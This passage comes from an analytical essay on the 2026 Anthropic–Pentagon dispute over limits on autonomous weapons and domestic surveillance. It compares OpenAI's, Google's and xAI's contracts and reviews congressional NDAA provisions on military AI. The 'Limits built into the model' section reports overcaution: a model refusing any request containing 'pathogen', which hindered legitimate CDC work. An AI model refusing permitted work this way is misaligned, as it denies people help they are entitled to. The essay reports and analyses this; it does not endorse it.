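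OpenAI means to enforce these lines differently. The Pentagon uses the models through the cloud and does not get copies to install on its own devices. OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers that check whether a request or an answer falls into a forbidden category. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this setup lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses its lines.

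If this works as described, it improves on Anthropic's position, because OpenAI could see a breach and block it immediately. In the earlier example, a drone that has lost its radio link could not use OpenAI's model to pick a target, because it could not reach the cloud where the model runs.

But OpenAI concludes from this that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons at all, which doesn't follow. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer, points out that a model in the cloud can steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. Running the model in the cloud also doesn't prevent the third version of the drone example, where software on the ground picks the vehicle and sends the coordinates.

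OpenAI's cleared staff may not be much of a safeguard either. A contract document obtained by The Intercept lets the company's engineers work at combatant commands, so some could see a good deal. But their job there is to help the government use the system, and Altman told his employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The lawyer Astral Codex Ten consulted also doubted that the Pentagon would give the engineers a meaningful role in sensitive work.

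Tillipman considers the safety stack potentially the most meaningful protection in the deal. But the deal also lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", and she asks which term prevails if the stack blocks a lawful use. In his January memorandum, Hegseth demanded models free from usage constraints, which suggests he would let the lawful use proceed. Trump sharpened the conflict in his June memorandum by telling agencies to ensure that no supplier can "prevent use of" a system on which American forces depend, since a safety stack prevents use whenever it blocks a request.

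### The same limits or similar words

OpenAI has published only extracts from the contract, and they are weaker than its red lines. Its red line on autonomous weapons has no exceptions, but the contract bars the system from directing such weapons on its own only where a law, a regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Neither the law of armed conflict nor Directive 3000.09 requires a person to choose each target. A drone that had passed the Pentagon's senior reviews could therefore probably use OpenAI's model without breaching this clause, though Anthropic's limit would have ruled it out.

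OpenAI also says the contract fixes the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the government cannot loosen the limits by changing them. The contract does cite the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which could matter now that Trump has ordered an update. But in the published text, that date appears in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers only to "Department policy", and the opening permission covers all lawful purposes without naming a date. The lawyer consulted for the Astral Codex Ten post thought it very doubtful that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

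The surveillance terms improved after OpenAI signed. The first version ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. The new terms, which OpenAI announced on 2 March, bar the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. They add that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with "commercially acquired" personal data. OpenAI says the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

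Critics went for the adverbs. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) that "intentional" was a "get out of jail free card", because the military could always say it hadn't meant to. Tillipman raises the same problem more soberly. If the system produces information about particular Americans as a by-product of some other task, the parties could argue over whether anyone intended surveillance. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even call it surveillance to build files on citizens from purchased data. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

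On a plain reading, the amended clause forbids the analyst's request about the city, because the analyst is deliberately tracking Americans with data from a broker, a source the clause names. The Pentagon's acceptance of the clause is surprising, because it had reportedly refused Anthropic's request for a ban on bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, describes that request. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI left the Pentagon to interpret the limits, which is how Tillipman explains the whole agreement. If so, the Pentagon kept control of what the surveillance limits mean, even though it accepted wording close to what Anthropic wanted. It accepted few limits on weapons beyond those in its own policy.

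OpenAI may not have understood the law it was relying on. When someone on X asked whether the Pentagon could analyze commercially available data on a large scale, Katrina Mulligan, the company's national security chief, replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Pentagon has bought and analyzed such data for years. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that OpenAI either knew its red lines were "fake" or read its contract differently from the Pentagon. He thought only publishing the whole contract would settle the matter.

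A lawsuit by The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, has since made some of the paperwork public but settled little. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract that calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted this within hours. In the version dated 27 February, the government blacked out the text under the same heading and a whole section called "System Oversight". That section might contain the power OpenAI says it has, but outsiders can't check. The draft does show that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses.

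### Limits built into the model

The Internet Governance Project thinks suppliers are wrong to rely on the model itself to control its users. It traces Anthropic's approach to a belief that engineers can build values into a technology, and calls technology "a crude instrument" for controlling moral behavior. By the group's account, Anthropic worried that Claude might help someone make a biological weapon, so it made the model refuse requests containing the word "pathogen". This hindered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has good reason to ask about pathogens. The group therefore thinks the Pentagon can legitimately worry that a built-in limit might stop Claude from doing something necessary, although it calls the designation excessive.

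The example is a little unfair, since Anthropic helped fix that problem, but the general point is right. A filter can't detect what a user intends to do, so a stricter one blocks more analysts like the one mapping the city, but also more disease researchers.

Suppliers can reduce needless refusals by making different models for different customers. According to Nossel, Anthropic said in its court complaint that the military's version of Claude is "less prone to refuse" requests that Claude would turn down from civilians. This approach relies on Anthropic trusting the military to use the answers properly, so the limit again depends on the contract, which is hard to enforce.

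OpenAI's cloud filters are more flexible than trained refusals because the company can correct a mistake without training a new model, but they would be no more accurate at identifying an analyst's purpose. The more reliably a supplier can block a use, the more it resembles the company the D.C. Circuit majority feared, one that shapes its product to withhold a function from the military.

The Internet Governance Project wants clear laws, outside oversight, and legal protection for companies that keep to meaningful safety standards. Without these, it argues, a competitor can immediately undercut any company that keeps a red line, though it doesn't conclude that companies should give up.

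### The suppliers that took Anthropic's place

In the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, before Anthropic's deadline passed, xAI reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok model on classified systems without restrictions. Google followed on 27 April, when it extended its Gemini models to classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

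Google's contract mentions both of Anthropic's concerns, saying that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". "Appropriate" is as flexible here as it is in Directive 3000.09, and the oversight condition could also apply to surveillance, in which case a supervised program of mass surveillance would be acceptable. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google cannot veto the government's uses and must adjust its safety settings and filters on request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google says that it has the same red lines as OpenAI.

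| Supplier | What the Pentagon may do | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the ban | Agreed military uses, but no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic trained the model but could not see or block requests |
| xAI | Any use, with no reported restrictions | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes, with clauses on surveillance and weapons tied to existing law and policy | OpenAI, by its own account |
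| Google | Any lawful government purpose, with a statement against both uses "without appropriate human oversight" | Google, but it must change them at the government's request |

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network deals with seven companies. Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. SpaceX now owns xAI. Oracle brought the number to eight. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms beyond "lawful operational use". She asked whether the terms were the same for all eight companies, whether any had been offered something Anthropic had not, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

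The replacement was nearly complete by the fall. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Michael's estimate on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. The work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier. Michael said that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, though he could be expected to say so. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute.

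Lawfare had predicted this, arguing that if Anthropic held firm the government would "simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". Just Security argued that because so few companies make leading models, they could have forced the Pentagon to accept limits by refusing together. But it had to update its article before the deadline to report that xAI had already signed. A joint refusal works only if every capable supplier takes part, and a supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms gets the contracts.

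### Whether Anthropic would keep its limits

Even a limit that works lasts only as long as the supplier wants to keep it. Gantt's main evidence that Anthropic might change its mind is the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced these rules with a looser version 3.0. *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, reports that the new version dropped a promise never to train a model unless Anthropic could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

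Kaplan's reasoning also fits the red lines, since competitors have now taken the Pentagon's business on looser terms. Yet news of the dropped promise came in the same week that Amodei refused Hegseth's ultimatum, so the company was abandoning one commitment while accepting serious consequences to keep another. The promise to stop training put more at risk, because it could leave Anthropic behind in its entire business, while the red lines excluded two uses by one customer. PauseAI is more critical, concluding that Anthropic kept the easier promise and dropped the one that might have slowed the race to build dangerous systems.

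New leadership could end the limits without any such announcement. Gantt notes that a different chief executive or board might quietly revise the contract, and the public could do nothing about it. The Pentagon would have to agree, but it has wanted a change since the fall of 2025. The weapons limit is especially vulnerable because a successor could declare the next model reliable and drop the limit without appearing to break a promise.

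Gantt also expects trouble from shareholders. In June 2026 Anthropic filed for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. Gantt argues that directors' fiduciary duty, their legal obligation to act in the interests of the company and its owners, "disfavors" a costly red line. That overstates the law. American courts rarely overrule an honest and informed business decision, and directors could defend this one on commercial grounds because little of Anthropic's revenue came from the Pentagon and its reputation for safety is valuable. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests.

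Shareholders could still put pressure on a chief executive whose principles are expensive without suing, by selling their shares or pushing for a replacement. How hard they push would depend on how much the limits cost the company. They would find it easy to forgive the loss of a contract worth $100 million a year, but not the loss of several billion dollars that Anthropic's executives feared in March.

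In March Nossel doubted that Amodei would hold out forever if the courts failed to block the government's measures. Her prediction faced its first serious test in September, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing rather than accept the clause. The limits have therefore survived one major defeat, while the chief executive who set them is still in charge and the company has not listed its shares.

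### What an unenforceable limit can still do

A red line can still be useful, partly because a supplier's refusal delays the customer. Claude was the only model used in the military's most sensitive work when Hegseth issued his ultimatum, and the Pentagon hadn't finished replacing it more than six months later. It is unclear how much, if at all, this delayed either forbidden use. Nobody has shown that the Pentagon was waiting to start one, and from late February it had a supplier whose terms would have allowed both.

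Publicity had a more definite effect. OpenAI's first surveillance terms did not mention purchased data. OpenAI amended them to cover it after a boycott of ChatGPT and an open letter in which hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic's position. Tillipman attributes the amendment to this backlash rather than to any legal review. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways in which AI could make legal surveillance possible. Few people would have read the first version so closely if Anthropic had not just refused a contract over the same issue. However the Pentagon chooses to interpret the clause on purchased data, it signed that clause with a company that had not required one in the original deal.

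In 2018 a staff revolt led Google to give up a Pentagon contract, but employees have less influence than that episode suggests. *Google's Gemini AI cleared for classified Pentagon operations* reports that in April 2026 more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter against the classified deal. Google went ahead anyway. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that news of the agreement broke within hours of the letter, so the signatories were probably too late to affect it.

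Yet in February Google had dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build swarms of autonomous drones that obey spoken commands. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that it withdrew after an internal ethics review. Google could keep that limit without monitoring anyone or going to court, because it only had to stop building the product. The Pentagon could look for another contestant, but it had no Google swarm software to use in secret. Anthropic could not do the same without leaving the military market altogether, because the Pentagon can use the same model to sort supply records or to sort people.

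## Whether private limits delay legislation or prompt it

A statute could bar the Pentagon from using any company's model to sort people while still allowing it to use one to sort supply records. Ramos, Gantt and Amodei have all called on lawmakers to act. But Gantt thinks private red lines make a statute less likely, while others credit Anthropic's refusal with getting Congress to consider military AI.

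### Gantt's claim about political pressure

Gantt argues that when a company's limits seem to do the job of a law, the people who would normally demand the law have less reason to. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect quietly. In such cases, he writes, "no one protests, no legislator convenes a hearing, and no vote is taken". Some of Anthropic's defenders call the red lines a sensible response to a dysfunctional Congress. Gantt answers that it is more dangerous to believe wrongly that protection exists than to see that it doesn't.

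Gantt's example begins after the Watergate scandal, when a Senate committee led by Frank Church exposed widespread domestic surveillance by the CIA and the FBI. The public reacted, and in 1978 Congress passed FISA, the law on foreign intelligence wiretaps. Congress amended the law in 2008, after the discovery of more domestic surveillance by the NSA. Gantt concludes that lasting protection takes exposure, outrage and then a law, and that Anthropic's red lines replace this process instead of starting it.

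The example shows that exposure can lead to a law. The companies involved had set no limits of their own, so it isn't evidence that such limits would have prevented the law. In one of the programs the Church Committee exposed, telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA and its predecessors copies of international telegrams for thirty years. Their cooperation helped keep the program hidden, and if one of them had publicly refused, the scandal might have come much sooner.

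The 2008 amendments are an awkward example of protection, because they created Section 702, which lets agencies collect some of Americans' messages without individual court orders. They also gave immunity from lawsuits to phone companies that had helped the NSA. Exposing a practice can therefore also lead Congress to legalize much of it.

Congress does not reliably act when there are no private limits, either. The military's purchases of phone location data became public in 2020. No AI company's contract gave anyone a false sense of security then, yet the practice was still legal six years later.

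Gantt also doesn't fully explain how the pressure for a law disappears. A secret contract can't falsely reassure the public, because the public doesn't know about it. It could reduce the demand for a law only by preventing the abuses that would have caused a scandal, which is a weak objection to it. His argument works better for limits that people have heard of and trust too much. Someone who read that Anthropic had stood up to the Pentagon might well assume that the problem was solved, although other suppliers had already accepted looser terms.

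Gantt's claim about pressure mainly concerns limits that a customer accepts quietly, so it doesn't contradict the view that a public refusal, as in this dispute, can help bring about a law. Bloomberg Law takes that view in its headline *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), which links the dispute directly to a Senate bill.

### The bills of 2026

By mid-June, Democrats had introduced at least five bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists one each from Senators Elissa Slotkin, Adam Schiff and Kirsten Gillibrand, one from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and one from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Reed is the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which drafts the Senate's version of the annual defense policy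 law (the NDAA), and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that handles defense spending.

In the U.S. Senate, Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* proposes rules on human judgment for autonomous weapons. Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* concentrates on design and safety, and also covers semi-autonomous weapons.

Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would go further than Anthropic on weapons by banning the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons, with a few exceptions. One exception would let a system pick its own targets to defend a base or a crewed vehicle against a fast or massed attack, provided it fired only at objects such as missiles and drones and an operator could stop it.

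If the Pentagon wanted any other autonomous weapon, it would have to ask Congress, explain why a semi-autonomous weapon could not do the job, and supply a legal opinion that the weapon's use would comply with the law of armed conflict. Congress would then have to pass a resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would lapse after three years. The Senate could debate the resolution for no more than ten hours, so opponents could not stall the vote. The drone in the earlier example, which picks its own target after jamming cuts its link, would need such a resolution. Gantt complained that a company had made a decision that belonged to Congress, and under this procedure Congress would make that decision for each type of weapon.

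The bill's surveillance rules are just as specific. The Pentagon could not use AI on data about Americans inside the country to match their identities across datasets, map their routines, chart their contacts, give them risk scores or build files on them. The analyst who wanted to map a city from phone data asked for several of these. The bill makes an exception for counterintelligence, but only to address "a specific, credible, and articulable threat" to the military, so a general worry about spies near a naval base would not be enough. It would also bar the Pentagon from using AI on purchased data mainly to get around other legal protections.

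The protection covers "United States persons" who are in the United States. Gillibrand takes the term from FISA, where it applies to citizens and permanent residents. The protection would therefore not cover a German exchange student in Boston or an American living in Berlin, although each falls under one of the two readings of Anthropic's limit.

Gillibrand's bill also covers uses that Anthropic's red lines don't. A senior official would have to approve software that recommends targets and AI for cyber operations outside the Pentagon's own networks before the military used either in an operation. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before the first use of each type. Suppliers of the most powerful models would have to report stolen model weights within 72 hours and seriously worrying model behavior within a week. The Pentagon would therefore learn more about its suppliers' models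 without suppliers learning more about how it uses them. The bill also does not protect suppliers that insist on their own limits.

### What the Senate committee adopted

The committee preferred the leadership's version. The Arms Control Association reports that its Republican majority accepted language that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam one. On 10 June the committee approved the whole NDAA by 18 votes to 9, according to Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The autonomous weapons and AI provisions would require the following:

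- Military personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control if it fails.
- The system must give its operators enough data to monitor it, and must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
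- The Pentagon must test systems in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behavior and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

Much of this comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The committee would also write the directive's review process into law. A defense secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute. That mattered more after 5 June, when Trump ordered an update of the directive and told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) write in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that the provision would effectively override that order if it became law.

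The deputy defense secretary might keep the power to waive the directive's senior reviews, which would leave a way around the rules. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that the committee does not directly address these waivers, so it is unclear whether they could continue. They suggest that Congress could write the directive into law while deliberately keeping some power to waive it. They would also consider an expiry date after one or two years, so that Congress would have to check whether the rules still suited the technology.

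The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the bill would also permit a separate military command for robotic and autonomous systems, potentially the first new combatant command since 2019. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons.

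### Anthropic's red lines and the Senate text

| Anthropic's red line | Senate committee text | The earlier example under the Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| No use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons | Allows autonomous weapons if people exercise appropriate judgment, operators can supervise and intervene, and the weapons pass testing | The drone could probably attack after losing its link, depending on what "supervise" means |
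| No use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans | Bans using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States, but is less specific than rival bills | The ban seems to cover mapping the city, but general wording leaves more room for argument |

The Senate text's effect on weapons depends mainly on when an operator must be able to intervene. Nobody can supervise or stop a drone once an enemy has jammed its link. If the requirement applies throughout an attack, a drone that loses contact must break off, and the text would forbid much of what Anthropic's limit forbids. If the drone only has to be designed for supervision in normal conditions, it could go on to attack, and the text would add little to the directive. The looser reading seems more likely, because the committee wants the military to have more of these drones and resistance to jamming is one of the main reasons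 to build them.

The rule on records could be harder to satisfy. The Pentagon would have to record the "logic" behind each choice of target, but Michael himself called large AI models a "black box" in his memorandum against Anthropic. A model can write an explanation, but it may not match what led the model to pick one vehicle over another.

If Congress passed these rules, Anthropic would have less reason to keep its weapons limit. Amodei justified that limit by citing unreliable models and a lack of oversight. The rules would provide some oversight, and the incident repository could show how often systems fail, a figure that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published.

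The sources emphasize different aspects of the committee's surveillance protections. Bloomberg Law reports a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, which sounds broader than Anthropic's limit because it is not limited to Americans or to mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association considers the protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The two accounts are compatible, because a ban can be broad without being specific. A short, sweeping ban leaves government lawyers more to interpret than Gillibrand's text, which lists the forbidden kinds of analysis and states when counterintelligence is an exception, and the Pentagon already denies that buying Americans' data in bulk is mass domestic surveillance. Gantt's worry applies here too, since voters who hear that Congress has banned AI surveillance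 may stop asking whether the ban works.

Even a loosely worded statutory ban would have a big advantage over Anthropic's contract, because it would also apply to OpenAI's and Google's models. The Pentagon's deals with those companies cover only lawful uses, so neither company would have to demand the restriction itself.

### The House bill and the unfinished law

The House Armed Services Committee took a lighter approach in its own version, which it approved by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June. According to Basumallik and colleagues, this version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons instead of setting detailed rules. The new policy would have to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and include procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and stops each use of force. Those procedures would help investigators after a wrongful strike, but the Pentagon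 would still write the policy and could later change most of it.

On 30 June the House voted down the terms for debating its defense bill. Those terms would also have attached an unrelated measure on voter eligibility. The House passed the bill in July by 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

The Senate did not get that far. On 14 July a vote to limit debate on taking up the bill failed, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records another motion to take it up on 27 July. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft, because that was the latest Senate version.

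On 22 October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, urged lawmakers to put "robust guardrails" in the final NDAA so that the Pentagon would protect safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. The appeal suggests that the AI rules in the committee's text might not survive into the final bill.

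POGO (2026), a group that monitors government waste and abuse, has described the bill as "almost done". Congress had still not enacted it in early December. That is late but not alarming, since the Congressional Research Service calculates that Congress has finished the defense bill an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, or in mid-November. The two chambers still have to agree on one text, and Trump has to sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. Negotiators could keep the Senate's rules, settle for the House's request for a new policy or drop both.

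### What the timing can show

The order of events is consistent with Anthropic's refusal having prompted Congress to act, but it is weak evidence. Amodei refused in February, and by mid-June a Republican-led committee had approved rules on both subjects he had raised. However, the sponsors introduced four of the five bills between 2 and 8 June, just as the Senate committee was starting work on the NDAA, which is when lawmakers who want to influence that bill have to act anyway.

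The Iran war is another likely cause. It began in the same weeks as the public dispute and made AI targeting front-page news. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report speculation that Claude played a part in the strike on the Iranian school, but the technology scholar Kevin Baker put more of the blame on Palantir's Maven system and the officials behind it. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and Baker wrote that Maven relied on a database that people had failed to update, and that others had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told the two reporters that Congress was responding to fears that autonomous systems might kill civilians without any clear human decision-maker.

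If Baker is right, Anthropic's weapons limit would not have prevented the strike. Reviewers in Gillibrand's approval process, which covers software that recommends targets, might have caught the outdated data if they had looked for it.

Congress was also interested in these subjects well before 2026. Three consecutive defense laws had required reports on Directive 3000.09, and in 2023 a bipartisan group sought the ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, which were not part of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon were poor for other reasons too. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration, and the committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) proposed limiting travel money for several Pentagon offices, including Hegseth's and Michael's.

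The surveillance clause is the best evidence that Anthropic made a difference. The Iran war explains why senators would want rules on lethal force, but not why they would add a ban on domestic monitoring. Directive 3000.09 contains no such ban, and the earlier reporting requirements were about weapons. In early 2026 Anthropic was the most prominent voice linking lethal force and domestic surveillance, and the committee addressed both. This evidence is indirect, because senators may have had other worries about the military's domestic role. The same bill has a section headed "Prohibition on provision of support to Department of Homeland Security".

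Public attention also produced rules that Anthropic would not have wanted. Trump's June memorandum, apparently a response to the dispute, bars suppliers from interfering with military AI systems. A president can issue such an order in a day, while Congress needs most of a year to pass a defense bill. As the 2008 amendments to FISA show, a scandal can lead the government to write rules that favor either side.

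The earlier period, when the Pentagon quietly accepted Anthropic's limits, gives Gantt some support. In the defense law for 2026, passed before the dispute became public, Congress did not restrict either use. It told the Pentagon to develop a common framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no performance thresholds and that its definition of a major system excludes systems with fewer than 500 users a year. But few lawmakers can have known about Anthropic's terms, so they are unlikely to explain why Congress did so little.

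On this evidence, the public refusal probably helped get AI rules into the Senate bill, although Congress might well have considered weapons rules without it. Nothing suggests that it delayed legislation. Gantt's claim about quiet limits is still plausible, but one case in which the limits became front-page news is not enough to test it. Congress passed FISA about two years after the Church Committee's final report, so a few months is a short time to judge either theory.

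Whether Congress enacts limits on military AI may have little to do with AI, because the only bill likely to include them is the NDAA, which is also contested on other grounds. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) describes politically charged debates over the Iran war before the committee's vote. In the Senate, Kelly voted against the bill even though it contained his own provision on military AI. He objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to Trump's decision to go to war in defiance of Congress, saying, "We cannot write them another blank check."

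### The office that would test the weapons

The Senate text would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office tests whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions, responsible for checking autonomous weapons. The office would have to ensure that they function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimize failures. This provision comes closest in the bill to answering Amodei's complaint that current models are not reliable enough.

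The Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Testing a weapon that chooses its own targets takes more work than testing an ordinary missile, because the testers have to try jamming, bad weather, decoys and crowds of civilians, and repeat much of this whenever the model changes. Hegseth wants suppliers to deliver new models within 30 days of their public release. With a third of its money, the office would have to test fewer systems, test them less thoroughly or delay their use. Congress can refuse the cut. If it accepts the cut and also passes the Senate's rules, the law will require the Pentagon to test these weapons, but the Pentagon will have far fewer people to do it.
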